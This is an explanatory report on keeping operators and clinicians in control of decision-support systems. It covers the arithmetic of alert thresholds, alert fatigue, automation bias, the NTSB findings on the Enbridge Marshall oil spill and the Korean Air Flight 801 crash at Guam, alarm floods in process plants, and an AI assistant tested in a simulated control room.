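# Keeping Operators and Clinicians in Control of AI Decision Support in Infrastructure and Healthcare

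## What decision support is and how a person stays in control of it

A decision-support system is software that warns, diagnoses or recommends while a person makes the decision. Hospitals use these systems to flag patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, or to warn doctors about risky drug orders. Control rooms for power grids, pipelines and chemical plants use them to point out abnormal readings and sometimes to suggest a fix. The operator is the person who acts on the output, such as an engineer at a console or a nurse or doctor on a ward.

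Limongi (2026), in *Deciding with the machine*, describes a nurse on a hospital ward at night who receives the third sepsis alert of the shift, again for a patient who seems stable on examination. After weeks of false alerts, the nurse dismisses it by reflex. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, mentions a control-room example from an automated plant, where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. In both cases people could make the final decision, but they had stopped using the system as its designers intended.

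A person's control over a decision support system depends largely on three design choices. The first is the alert threshold, which is the score or measured value at which the system raises an alert. The second is the explanation interface, the part of the display that shows why the system reached its output, such as which readings raised a risk score. The third is how much effort an override takes, from a single click to a typed justification. An override is the operator's decision to reject, dismiss or act against the output.

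An alert is any message the system sends to get the operator's attention. Control rooms call it an alarm, but hospitals often use "alarm" only for signals from bedside monitors. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (Xie, Liu and He, 2026) treats alerts and alarms separately because software messages and device signals have different sources and call for different responses.

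### Levels and functions of automation

A person can hold the final say in different ways. An approver must agree before anything happens, as when a doctor signs a drug order that software has drafted. A supervisor watches a system that acts by itself and can step in, as a pilot does with an autopilot. A reviewer sees the record only after the system has acted, and can correct its settings but cannot stop the action.

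Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens describe a ten-level scale of automation in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000). At level 1 the person does everything by hand. Decision support in the strict sense extends up to level 5, where the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 the computer gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before it acts, at level 7 it acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it acts without involving the person.

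The scale describes who decides, but much of the work comes before the decision. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore distinguish four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A sepsis model automates most of the gathering and analysis by pulling vital signs and laboratory results from the patient's record and turning them into a score, while staff still choose and act. A grid assistant that ranks possible switching operations also automates part of the choice. An operator can therefore approve every action and still depend on software for all the information and analysis behind the approval.

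The time available also limits the options. Bainbridge noted that manual shutdown works where a process can wait several minutes for the operator to understand what is happening. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, only an automatic response is quick enough. She advised against building the process at all if nobody can build a reliable automatic response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Requiring a person to approve a computer's advice can also add to that person's work. Bainbridge cited a study by Ephrath in which computer advice made overall performance worse because the operators made the decisions anyway and had to check the computer as well.

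### What automation leaves to people

Bainbridge's central argument is that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates every task a machine can do and leaves them the tasks nobody could work out how to automate. These tend to be the hardest: noticing that the automatic control has gone wrong, diagnosing the fault and taking over.

Monitoring an automated process does not maintain the skills needed to take it over. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. Because manual skill decays without use, someone who has monitored an automated plant for years may in effect be a beginner again. That person is then called to take over when something is already wrong and the process needs more skill than usual. Knowledge of the plant also fades, since people recall best what they use often. Taking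 over also requires knowing what the process is doing at that moment. Manual operators would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this, but an operator whom an alarm has just summoned has had no chance to do so.

People are bad at monitoring. Citing vigilance experiments, Bainbridge wrote that a person can pay effective visual attention to a display on which very little happens for only about half an hour. An automatic alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. A deeper problem is that companies install the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then ask the operator to judge whether its decisions are acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

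Bainbridge's paper bases its argument on other people's studies, and most of it concerns machines that control a process, not ones that advise. Decision support reduces the problem somewhat, because the operator still chooses and acts every day. But if software does the analysis, the operator gets less practice at it, and researchers have since looked for this loss of skill, called deskilling, among doctors in cancer screening. Bainbridge proposed a short spell of hands-on control in each shift or, failing that, regular practice on a simulator. She added that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the largest investment in training.

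### Why most alerts can be false

Even an accurate system will raise mostly false alerts if the problem it looks for is rare. Suppose 30 of 1,000 patients (3%) are developing sepsis. A system with a sensitivity of 60%, meaning that it flags 60% of real problems, will flag 18 of those 30 patients and miss 12. If its specificity is 94%, meaning that it correctly leaves 94% of problem-free cases unflagged, it will also wrongly flag 6% of the other 970 patients, or about 58 people. Staff will then receive about 76 alerts, of which 18 are correct. The system's positive predictive value, the share of alerts that point to a real problem, is therefore about 24%.

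These figures are close to those from a real hospital group. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version of a sepsis model from Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records. At Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, sepsis occurred in 3.5% of the hospital visits they analysed. With the threshold set for 60% sensitivity, specificity was 94% and 25% of the flagged visits involved sepsis.

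A hospital that does not want to miss 12 patients in 30 can lower the threshold. Suppose this raises sensitivity to 80% and reduces specificity to 80%.

| Per 1,000 patients, 30 of them ill | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 60% | 80% |
| Specificity | 94% | 80% |
| True alerts | 18 | 24 |
| False alerts | 58 | 194 |
| Ill patients with no alert | 12 | 6 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 24% | 11% |

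Six more ill patients and 136 more healthy ones get an alert. This example is also realistic. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the same Epic model silently at the Mass General Brigham hospitals. At a threshold of 9 out of 100, it caught 82.4% of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged 19.3% of the other visits. Sepsis was present in 11.4% of the visits it flagged.

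All of these figures count each patient or visit once, which makes the system look better than it is. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) analysed the model's scores at three hospitals around Boston. They found 6 false alerts for each true one when they counted by hospital stay, and 24 when they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The second figure is nearer to what a nurse on the ward would experience.

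### Where the threshold should go

Whether 136 extra false alerts are a fair price for six extra patients depends on what each kind of error costs. Let *p* be the probability that a patient has the problem. Let C_false be the extra cost of an alert when there is no problem, such as a wasted trip to the bedside, and let C_miss be the extra cost of silence when there is one. An alert has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_false, because it does harm only if the patient is well. Silence has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss. The alert is the cheaper choice when

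(1 − *p*) × C_false < *p* × C_miss,

and rearranging for *p* gives the rule: alert when

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a missed problem and a false alert are equally bad, the system should alert when the probability of a problem is above 50%. If a miss is 99 times as bad, it should alert above 1%.

Medicine has used this reasoning for decades. Pauker and Kassirer worked out thresholds for testing and treating patients in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates the treatment threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H) for the simplest case, in which no further test is available. B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. Replacing B with C_miss and H with C_false gives the same formula.

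Few doctors could put numbers on the harm of a missed case and of a false alarm, but many could say how much wasted effort they would accept. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* gives the example of a urologist who would take biopsies from at most ten men to find one aggressive prostate cancer. This urologist accepts nine unnecessary biopsies for one useful one, so a delayed diagnosis counts nine times as much as a needless biopsy and the threshold is 10%. At the same ratio, the higher threshold in the sepsis table is well worth using, because its 18 true alerts count for 162 against 58 false ones. Lowering the threshold would do more harm than good, because the six additional true alerts count for only 54 against 136 additional false ones. A hospital would have to regard a miss as about 23 times as bad as a false alert to justify the change.

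The rule needs an actual probability, and many systems do not supply one. Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 on the Epic model does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis, so a hospital has to use its own records to find out what risk each score corresponds to. Even with a true probability, a threshold that looks reasonable can be far too high. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a system for predicting deterioration within twelve hours that had a fixed threshold of 0.72. Hardly any patient's risk reaches that level, and the system caught only 12.9% of the hospital stays in which a patient deteriorated.

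### Alert fatigue and automation bias

The cost rule treats each alert as a separate event, but the same nurse receives all of them, and false alerts affect how the nurse responds to true ones. Alert fatigue is a slower or weaker response to alerts after many that did not matter. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding alerts can become a habit, so that clinicians also override alerts that could have prevented harm. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review, reports cases in which alarms were deliberately disabled or avoided because nursing staff had previously experienced unsustainable fatigue.

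It is less certain how strongly the number of alerts drives this. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a study of British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported losing more vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. But the nurses rated their own vigilance, and busy wards differ from quiet ones in many other ways.

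Even a small effect would be enough to make the lower threshold less safe. Suppose that staff act on 90% of true alerts at the higher threshold in the table. About 16 of the 18 ill patients with an alert then get help. If the 194 false alerts at the lower threshold reduce that response rate to 60%, only about 14 of the 24 ill patients with an alert get help.

The rule misses this because C_false leaves out a false alert's effect on later responses. If one false alert lowers the chance of a response to each of the next *T* true alerts by an amount *d*, C_false should be replaced with C_false + *d* × *T* × C_miss. With the urologist's ratio, C_false is 1 and C_miss is 9. If staff would otherwise respond to every alert, and a false alert lowers the chance of a response to each of the next 100 true alerts by just a tenth of a percentage point, the added term is 0.9, nearly as large as C_false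 itself. The right threshold then rises from 10% to about 17%. This adjustment is hard to make in practice because hospitals seldom know *d*.

Fatigue makes operators ignore a system that is right. Automation bias is the opposite failure, and according to *Augmentation or erosion?* aviation researchers were the first to describe it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two forms, errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, the operator follows the system's wrong advice despite evidence against it. Researchers have measured this by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice. In an error of omission, the operator misses a problem, or fails to act on it, because the system did not flag it. Limongi gives the example of a newly qualified nurse who notices a patient getting subtly worse but puts off telling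 anyone because the system has flagged nothing.

The absence of an alert is some evidence that a patient is well, but weaker evidence than that nurse assumed. At the higher threshold in the table, 924 of the 1,000 patients raise no alert, and 12 of them are ill. A patient with no alert therefore has a 1.3% chance of sepsis, down from 3%, so the absence of an alert is a poor reason to disregard a patient who looks worse than an hour ago. Omission errors also complicate the obvious remedy for alert fatigue, which is to raise the threshold. With a higher threshold, the system misses more ill patients, and each miss does more harm if staff have come to rely on the alerts.

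### What an override rate can and cannot show

Hospitals can easily count how often staff override alerts, but the override rate alone is a poor measure of safety. A high rate may reflect fatigue or carelessness, or staff may have been right to override the alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites override rates between 49% and 96% for drug interaction warnings.

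Of the 76 alerts at the higher threshold, 58 are false and 18 are true. A perfect nurse would override all the false ones and act on all the true ones, for an override rate of 76%. A nurse who dismissed 76% of alerts at random would have the same rate, but would dismiss the alerts for about 14 of the 18 ill patients. A rate near zero would not be reassuring either, because it could mean that the alerts were excellent or that staff were carrying out whatever the system proposed.

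The reasons users give for overriding an alert provide some evidence of whether the override was justified. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports on an alert about treating high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. The alert fired 1,243 times, and users overrode it 59.6% of the time. Their most common reason was that they would repeat the blood pressure measurement, which is sensible before changing a patient's medication. Others wrote that the patient could not tolerate the recommended drug. However, users can choose a reason from a list in a second, and their choice does not prove that anyone measured the blood pressure again.

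Limongi proposes that nurses record their disagreement with one click and that hospitals use the pattern of disagreements to recalibrate the system. He warns against requiring a written justification for every disagreement, because that makes it easier to agree with the system even when it is wrong. He makes the proposal in an editorial and reports no trial of it. Someone would also have to find out what happened to the patients afterwards, both those whose alerts staff dismissed and those whose alerts they followed. Even a complete audit of overrides would miss the 12 ill patients in the example who never set off an alert.

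## Two accidents: a pipeline leak alarm overruled and an altitude warning switched off

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, has reported on one accident in which staff explained away correct alarms and another in which managers had already switched the alarm off. Neither system used AI. The first compared oil flows with a hydraulic model, and the second compared an aircraft's altitude with a stored terrain map. The accidents are still relevant because each isolates one design choice. The pipeline accident shows what can happen when staff can dismiss an alarm too easily, while the air accident involved suppression, a rule that withholds alerts under set conditions. Investigators had recordings and computer logs in both cases, so they could follow events almost minute by minute.

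### How software infers a leak

Leak-detection software of this kind does not sense oil on the ground. It does bookkeeping on the oil in the pipe. In simplified form,

imbalance = volume pumped in − volume delivered − change in the volume stored in the pipe.

Enbridge, a Canadian pipeline company, used leak-detection software called the Material Balance System. According to the NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), the software used live readings of pressure, flow, temperature and density to calculate what each section of pipe should be carrying, then compared the result with the flow meters. In a sound pipe the difference, or imbalance, should be close to zero. If it passed a threshold, the software raised an alarm. A "5-minute" alarm meant the largest leak rate, a "20-minute" alarm a smaller one and a "2-hour" alarm the smallest.

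The model can get the stored volume wrong because it assumes that the pipe is full of liquid. Where the pressure drops low enough, usually on high ground, some of the oil turns to vapour and leaves a gap, which engineers call column separation. When the pumps restart, oil has to fill the gap before it reaches the far end, so more goes in than comes out, as in a leak. Staff close a vapour gap by raising the pressure, often by pumping harder, but if there is a leak they have to stop pumping.

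A rupture also empties part of the pipe, so the software indicates column separation there. Staff could therefore rule out a rupture because of a sign that one had happened.

### Seventeen hours at Marshall

Enbridge's Line 6B carried crude oil from Griffith, Indiana, across Michigan to Sarnia, Ontario. Staff in Edmonton, Alberta, ran it in 12-hour shifts, each with an operator at the console, two shift leads and an analyst who interpreted the output of the leak detection software. On July 25, 2010, the pipe broke near Marshall, Michigan, in the last minute of a planned shutdown. The NTSB reconstructed what followed (times are Eastern).

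| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:58 p.m. | The pipe ruptures, and pressure alarms appear within seconds |
| By 6:03 p.m. | The leak software raises a 5-minute alarm |
| 6:05 p.m. | The analyst blames column separation; the alarm soon clears because the oil has stopped flowing |
| 8:00–8:30 p.m. | The second shift takes over; its console operator and one shift lead hear nothing about the leak alarm |
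| 9:25 p.m. | A resident reports a strong smell to the emergency services; firefighters look for natural gas and find none |
| 4:04 a.m. | Staff restart the line, and leak alarms begin eight minutes later |
| 5:03 a.m. | Staff shut the line down |
| 7:20 a.m. | Staff restart the line again, with more leak alarms |
| 7:52 a.m. | Staff shut the line down again |
| 8:00–8:30 a.m. | The third shift takes over |
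| After 10:16 a.m. | A regional manager agrees to a third restart |
| 11:17 a.m. | A gas utility worker phones to report oil in a creek |
| 11:18 a.m. | Staff close the valves on either side of the break |

About 843,000 gallons (3.2 million litres) of oil escaped. Staff had pumped 81% of it into the broken pipe during the two restarts. By 2012 the cleanup had cost more than $767 million, and about 320 people had reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil, though nobody died.

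Enbridge had adopted a rule to prevent this kind of error after another of its pipelines ruptured in Minnesota in 1991. In that accident, the Edmonton staff attributed the alarms to column separation and faulty instruments and kept pumping for more than an hour. Under the new rule, which staff called the 10-minute rule, they had to shut down and isolate the line if they could not explain abnormal pressure or flow within ten minutes. A related procedure listed "leak triggers", such as a sudden drop in pressure or an active leak alarm. Staff had ten minutes to rule out a leak if there were one or two triggers, but had to shut the line down immediately and make emergency calls to field staff if there were three or more.

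The NTSB identified three triggers in the first few minutes after the rupture. The line was already shutting down, so the evening shift's important mistake was sending nobody to look.

### How staff explained the alarms away

During the first restart, the pressure beyond Marshall stayed close to zero. After about 20 minutes the operator told a shift lead that the line was past its ten-minute limit, but the shift lead and the analyst told the operator to keep pumping. The other shift lead then used an unapproved draft procedure that let staff estimate how long a known gap would take to fill and start counting the ten minutes only after that. By 5 a.m. the operator was pumping in about 396,000 gallons an hour, but the Sarnia terminal had received only 71,062 gallons since the restart. Under another Enbridge procedure, a difference of more than 10% counted as a confirmed leak.

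The control room's practice of calling alarms "valid" or "false" made this one easy to dismiss. According to the NTSB, the analysts' own flowchart required them to report that the software was unreliable when it indicated column separation, and to leave the decision to the operator. But the control room expected them to choose one of the two labels. Staff needed a manager's approval to restart after a valid alarm, but not after a false one. At 6:35 a.m. a shift lead phoned the on-call supervisor and asked the analyst which it was. The analyst answered "false", because the software could not be trusted during column separation. Staff then treated an inconclusive alarm as evidence that there was no leak, and the supervisor told them to try again.

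The console operator formally had the final say over stopping the line, but in practice the analyst's explanation decided the matter, and the NTSB described the analyst as the team's de facto leader. The analyst later told investigators that checking the pressures for a leak was the operator's job, so each could leave it to the other to determine whether there was a leak.

The staff's experience also misled them. The same analyst estimated that column separation accounted for three of the five calls in a typical shift. Few of the staff had ever dealt with a rupture, and the simulator they trained on did not include alarms from the leak software. The NTSB thought it "natural" for them to assume the usual cause, but its chair, Deborah Hersman, publicly compared them to the Keystone Kops, the bungling policemen of silent film, according to the trade magazine ISHN. The written finding is more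 useful because replacing one careless crew would not have fixed the problem. Two analysts on different shifts, one with 20 years' experience as an operator, made the same mistake, and staff in the same control room had made it in 1991.

The NTSB traced the rupture itself to cracks that Enbridge had left unrepaired after a 2005 inspection, not to the control room. In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB also blamed inadequate training and the company's failure to teach local people and emergency services how to recognise a spill.

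### The altitude warning at Guam

At 1:42 a.m. on August 6, 1997, Korean Air Flight 801, a Boeing 747 from Seoul, hit Nimitz Hill about three miles short of the runway at Guam, a US territory. Of the 254 people on board, 228 died. The NTSB's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000) describes an approach in darkness and rain while the airport's glideslope, a radio beam that guides aircraft down to the runway, was out of service for rebuilding. Without it, the crew had to descend in steps, with a minimum altitude for each stretch. Less than a minute before the crash, the captain, who had said he was sleepy, asked whether the glideslope was working. By then the aircraft had descended below two of the minimum altitudes too early.

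Air traffic controllers had software for this situation, called the minimum safe altitude warning. It takes the altitude that an aircraft's transponder reports, predicts where the aircraft is heading and compares both with a terrain map. If the aircraft is too low, or soon will be, the software alerts the controller with a sound and a signal on the radar screen. The pilots hear about it only if a controller tells them. Because every landing aircraft must approach the ground, the software applies special rules near runways. If the map or these rules don't suit the site, the software raises nuisance alerts about safe aircraft.

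The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, installed the warning at Guam in 1990 to cover a radius of 55 nautical miles. In 1993 it developed a version that withheld every alert within 54 nautical miles. This left cover only in a ring one nautical mile wide, 3.6% of the original area, and none around the airport at its centre. FAA representatives told the NTSB that the change was a temporary way to reduce nuisance warnings, but the FAA could not document the specific reasons. *Boeing 747-300*, the FAA's later account of the accident, attributes the change to "reliability concerns".

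The temporary fix was introduced in February 1995 and was still in use two and a half years later. FAA evaluators noted it in July 1995, but only for information, so nobody had to act on it. The FAA carried it over into new software in April 1996, and the evaluators did not mention it in their next report, in April 1997.

The FAA had good reason to be careful with such gaps. In 1989 an airliner approaching Kansas City struck transmission cables, and the altitude warning did not sound because the FAA had inhibited it in that area. The NTSB recommended keeping these areas as small as possible, and the FAA issued guidance to do so. The NTSB closed the recommendation as satisfied in January 1994, the same month the FAA delivered the new software to Guam. After a crash near Washington killed 12 people later that year, the FAA reviewed the warning's settings at 190 facilities. Its records list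 Guam as reviewed in July 1995.

### What 64 seconds could have done

After the accident, the FAA's technical centre ran a simulation without the 54-mile gap. In it, the software raised an alert at 1:41:22, as the aircraft descended through 1,700 feet, about 64 seconds before impact. On the night of the accident, a second radar system, which covered a wider area and had no gap, raised a visual-only alert six seconds before the crash.

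The NTSB concluded that an alert at 1:41:22 would have left enough time for the radar controller to notice it and call the airport tower, for the tower to radio the crew, and for the crew to climb, in findings that the FAA (2022) reproduces. The radar controller had passed the flight to the tower 40 seconds before that time and could no longer speak to the crew, but was still responsible for monitoring the flight. This controller was also on the line to another control centre until about 1:41:30. The tower's radar display was not yet certified for use.

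That is plausible but not certain. When the FAA restored the warning, controllers got about 18 nuisance alerts a day. That is a low rate by the standards for industrial control rooms, but almost none of the alerts would be real. At that rate, controllers would have received about 16,000 false alerts between February 1995 and the alert for Flight 801. The crew's response to the aircraft's own warning system is another reason for doubt. About nine seconds before impact, the system warned that the aircraft was descending too fast. The first officer answered "sink rate okay" and a second later called for the crew to abandon the landing.

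The NTSB blamed mainly the flight crew. It found that the captain had not briefed or flown the approach properly and that the other two crew members had not monitored it effectively. The captain's fatigue and Korean Air's training contributed to those failures. The NTSB also found that the FAA's decision to inhibit the warning and its poor management of the system contributed to the accident.

### What people could have known at the time

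False alarms contributed to both accidents. In Edmonton, they made it easy for staff to explain away a real alarm. In Guam, the altitude warning had been switched off to prevent them, which also blocked a real one. The Guam error was harder to catch because the approach radar gave no alert whether an aircraft was safe or about to hit a hill, while the Edmonton staff had new evidence at every restart and could have changed their minds each time. Operators in the 2003 North American blackout had a similar problem when their alarm software failed without their knowledge.

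In hindsight, every alarm looks like proof that the pipe had broken, but the staff had to act on what they knew at the time. The cost rule for setting alert thresholds gives a rough idea of how sure they needed to be. Suppose that keeping the line shut and sending someone to inspect it would have cost $1 million, and that the restarts accounted for 81% of the cleanup bill, or $621 million. Staff should then have kept the line shut if the chance of a rupture was above 1 / (1 + 621), or about 0.16%.

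The leak alarm alone may not have justified even that much suspicion. In 2010 staff called the analyst about leak alarms an average of 1.6 to 4.2 times a shift, or roughly 1,200 to 3,100 times a year. Even with one rupture a year, fewer than one call in 1,000 would have been about a rupture. The evening shift could also explain the alarm without a leak, because pressures swing during any shutdown. During the first restart, the second shift's analyst found that the software had the wrong settings for some closed valves, which made its output less believable.

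But by 5 a.m., staff had much more evidence of a leak than an alarm. The NTSB pointed out that the elevation profile on their own system showed little high ground near Marshall. Over the previous year, the control room had attributed only three leak alarms on Line 6B to column separation, none of them near Marshall. Most of the oil was not arriving. The console operator told the Sarnia terminal that the line had either drained or was leaking, and said after the second restart, "Something about this feels wrong." The terminal operator told investigators about raising the possibility of a leak with the shift leads and the analyst. The next morning, an operator on the third shift found the large pressure drop from the evening before in stored readings that had been available all night.

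The regional manager also doubted there was a rupture because nobody had phoned the company to report a smell. In fact, residents had been calling the emergency services since the previous evening, but neither the dispatchers nor the firefighters had contacted Enbridge.

The hindsight objection therefore excuses some of the first shift's mistake but little of the second's. The 10-minute rule required operators to stop when they could not explain what they saw, even if they had not diagnosed a rupture, and the second shift knew at the time that it had passed the limit.

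The objection protects the Guam controller from blame for missing an alert that the approach radar never gave, but not for failing to monitor the flight. It is a weaker defense of the FAA. Nobody could have predicted this crash, but the agency knew from Kansas City that an inhibited area could hide real danger. It also had a better option than switching off 96% of the coverage, which was to adjust the software to reduce false alerts. It did this seventeen days after the crash and restored the warning in full.

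### Rules on pipeline control rooms

The main US rule on pipeline control rooms is older than the Marshall accident. In 2005 the NTSB studied 13 pipeline accidents and found that control-room staff had been slow to recognise the leak in 10 of them. Congress responded with a law in 2006, and the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), the federal regulator, issued the rule in 2009. Companies had until August 2011, a year after the Marshall accident, to comply with most of it.

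The rule, section 195.446 of the federal pipeline regulations, requires companies to manage fatigue, review their alarms and record shift handovers. Each month they must also identify safety-related measuring points that have produced false alarms or whose alarms stayed inhibited longer than the work required. A similar monthly check at Guam would have shown a manager about 30 times before the crash that the warning was missing.

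After Marshall, the NTSB asked PHMSA to require team training and to extend its qualification rules to everyone involved in operating decisions. Enbridge had regularly retested its console operators, but not its shift leads, analysts or supervisors. In 2017 PHMSA added team training to the rule and required companies to define the role and qualifications of anyone who can direct or overrule the person at the console. A separate 2022 rule requires companies to close the valves on many new or replaced pipelines within 30 minutes of identifying a rupture. That limit would not have helped at Marshall, because staff closed the valves a minute after the phone call but took 17 hours to identify the rupture.

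Enbridge itself introduced procedures for documenting shift handovers, installed more flow meters and barred staff and supervisors from overriding approved procedures. It also limited analysts to reporting whether an alarm was valid. This stops them from proposing another restart, but they must still give the yes-or-no answer that had misled the control room, and they cannot report that the software is unable to tell. The National Energy Board, then Canada's pipeline regulator, later carried out its own compliance check of the Edmonton control room.

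### Rules on altitude warnings

After the Guam crash, the FAA tested the altitude warning at 192 facilities and found two that were not working properly. A closer review found problems the tests had missed. The NTSB reports that at two facilities the warning altitudes were hundreds of feet too low because staff had entered heights above the ground where the software expected heights above sea level. Staff also disagreed about who had the authority to change the settings. The FAA then brought software changes under central control and planned regular checks of each system. Even so, when a small jet crashed near Houston in January 1998, investigators found a warning threshold set at 100 feet instead of the 402 feet called for in FAA guidance.

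The FAA did not ban switching off the warning. At Aspen, Colorado, it left the warning off because the mountains caused so many false alerts, but it told pilots it had done so. At the time of the Guam crash, an FAA order let facilities switch off the warning temporarily if they sent in a brief written report, and later editions of the order have kept this rule.

A larger change came in 2000, when the FAA required US-registered turbine aircraft with six or more passenger seats to carry a terrain warning system by 2005. The system compares the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map and alerts the pilots directly, so the warning no longer depends on a controller noticing it and passing it on.

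## Alarm floods in process plants and an AI assistant tested in a simulated control room

In both of these accidents, people received very few alarms, or none in time. Operators of refineries and chemical plants can face the opposite problem, called an alarm flood, when alarms arrive faster than anyone can read them.

On July 24, 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery near Milford Haven in Wales injured 26 people and caused about £48 million of damage. A lightning storm had upset several units that morning, and operators spent about five hours trying to steady them. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, found that a control valve had stayed shut while the control system showed it as open. Because of the shut valve, liquid kept flowing into a vessel but could not flow out. It overflowed into the pipes leading to the flare, which burned off unwanted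 gas, and broke a corroded section of pipe.

In the last 11 minutes, the two operators on duty faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Even if they had shared the alarms equally and spent only 30 seconds on each, they would have needed almost 70 minutes. In its 1997 investigation report, HSE criticised the prioritisation of the alarms as well as their number, because the operators could not easily tell safety-critical alarms from routine ones. According to HSE's short case study *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the screen graphics gave no overview of the process, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

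### What counts as an alarm

After Milford Haven, the industry began to treat alarms as something to design and maintain, a practice called alarm management. The basic test for an alarm is whether the operator has to act on it. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, draws the lesson that companies should document the operator's response to each alarm and limit the number of alarms to what one person can monitor. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* adds that the operator must have enough time to respond before the situation gets worse.

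Many alarms fail this test. If a pump has started as planned, nobody needs to act, so the message belongs in a log. If an operator needs five minutes to fix a fault and the alarm sounds 20 seconds before a tank overflows, the plant needs an earlier alarm or an automatic shutdown.

The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association, a British industry body, published targets for alarm rates in its guide EEMUA 191 in 1999, and the International Society of Automation did the same in its standard ISA-18.2 in 2009. Under both, about one alarm every ten minutes per operator, or roughly 150 a day, is acceptable in normal running. Under ISA-18.2, the most an operator can manage is about twice that, and more than ten alarms in ten minutes is a flood. The rate at Milford Haven was 25 times the flood threshold.

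A daily average can hide a flood, so ISA-18.2 also recommends that floods take up less than 1% of the time. A plant could meet that target even if an operator spent about seven hours a month in a flood (43 of about 4,320 ten-minute periods). The targets are rules of thumb based on industry experience, so a plant that meets them is not necessarily safe.

Engineers have several ways to reach the targets:

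- **Priorities.** They rank each alarm by how serious the consequences would be and how soon the operator must act. The usual advice is to make about 80% of alarms low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. If most alarms are high priority, the label no longer helps an operator choose.
- **Grouping.** When a pump stops, flow, pressure and level may all fall and set off separate alarms. Software can show these as one alarm, or withhold low-flow alarms from a pump that staff have switched off on purpose.
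- **Shelving.** An operator can silence a nuisance alarm for a limited time, after which it comes back automatically. The altitude warning at Guam had no such time limit.

Grouping alarms works only for combinations that engineers have foreseen, and shelving them one at a time helps little when a new one arrives every few seconds. A decision-support system could instead identify what has gone wrong and suggest what to do.

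### How the AI assistant chooses an action

Researchers at the Politecnico di Torino in Italy, Technological University Dublin and partner organisations built such an assistant for a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2023) describes the assistant. Its main component is an influence diagram, a graph that links possible causes, the operator's decisions and their outcomes. For example, the graph connects the flow of nitrogen into a methanol tank to the tank's pressure, and that pressure to the chance that the tank explodes or collapses. The team worked out most of these links from the physics of the plant, such as the gas law that relates pressure to volume.

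The assistant first looks for readings that do not fit together. If *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on are the separate readings, it calculates

conflict = log [ P(*e*₁) × P(*e*₂) × … / P(*e*₁, *e*₂, …) ].

The top of the fraction is how often the readings would occur together if they were unrelated, and the bottom is how often the model predicts they will occur together. A result above zero means the combination is suspiciously rare.

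Suppose the nitrogen control is in automatic mode 90% of the time and the flow is low 5% of the time. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide 4.5% of the time. But automatic mode is supposed to keep the flow up, so in the model they coincide only 0.1% of the time. The fraction is 4.5/0.1, or 45, and its logarithm is positive, so the assistant flags a conflict. It then adds a possible fault, such as a failed control valve, to the list of readings and repeats the calculation. If the result drops below zero, the fault explains the conflict, and the assistant reports the fault.

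Next, the assistant compares the actions open to the operator. For each action *a*, it adds up the value of every possible outcome *h*, weighted by its probability given the readings *e*:

expected utility of *a* = Σ P(*h* | *e*) × U(*a*, *h*).

The utility U is mostly a monetary cost, with a tank explosion set at about $1 million. The diagram covers the next ten minutes in one-minute steps, and the assistant recommends the actions with the highest expected utility.

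The diagram works with ranges rather than exact values, so it might advise the operator to switch off automatic control and set the nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. A second program then picks an exact value, such as 5.6. The team trained this program by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest reward. Here, the reward was for keeping the process close to its target. The reasoning behind the number is hard to check, so the assistant shows the number only if it lies within the diagram's range. Otherwise, the operator sees only the range.

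The operator sees the suspected fault, its possible consequences and a short list of steps, clicks a button to acknowledge them, and then carries out each step by hand. Overruling the assistant takes no effort, because none of the steps happen unless the operator carries them out.

### Four control rooms compared

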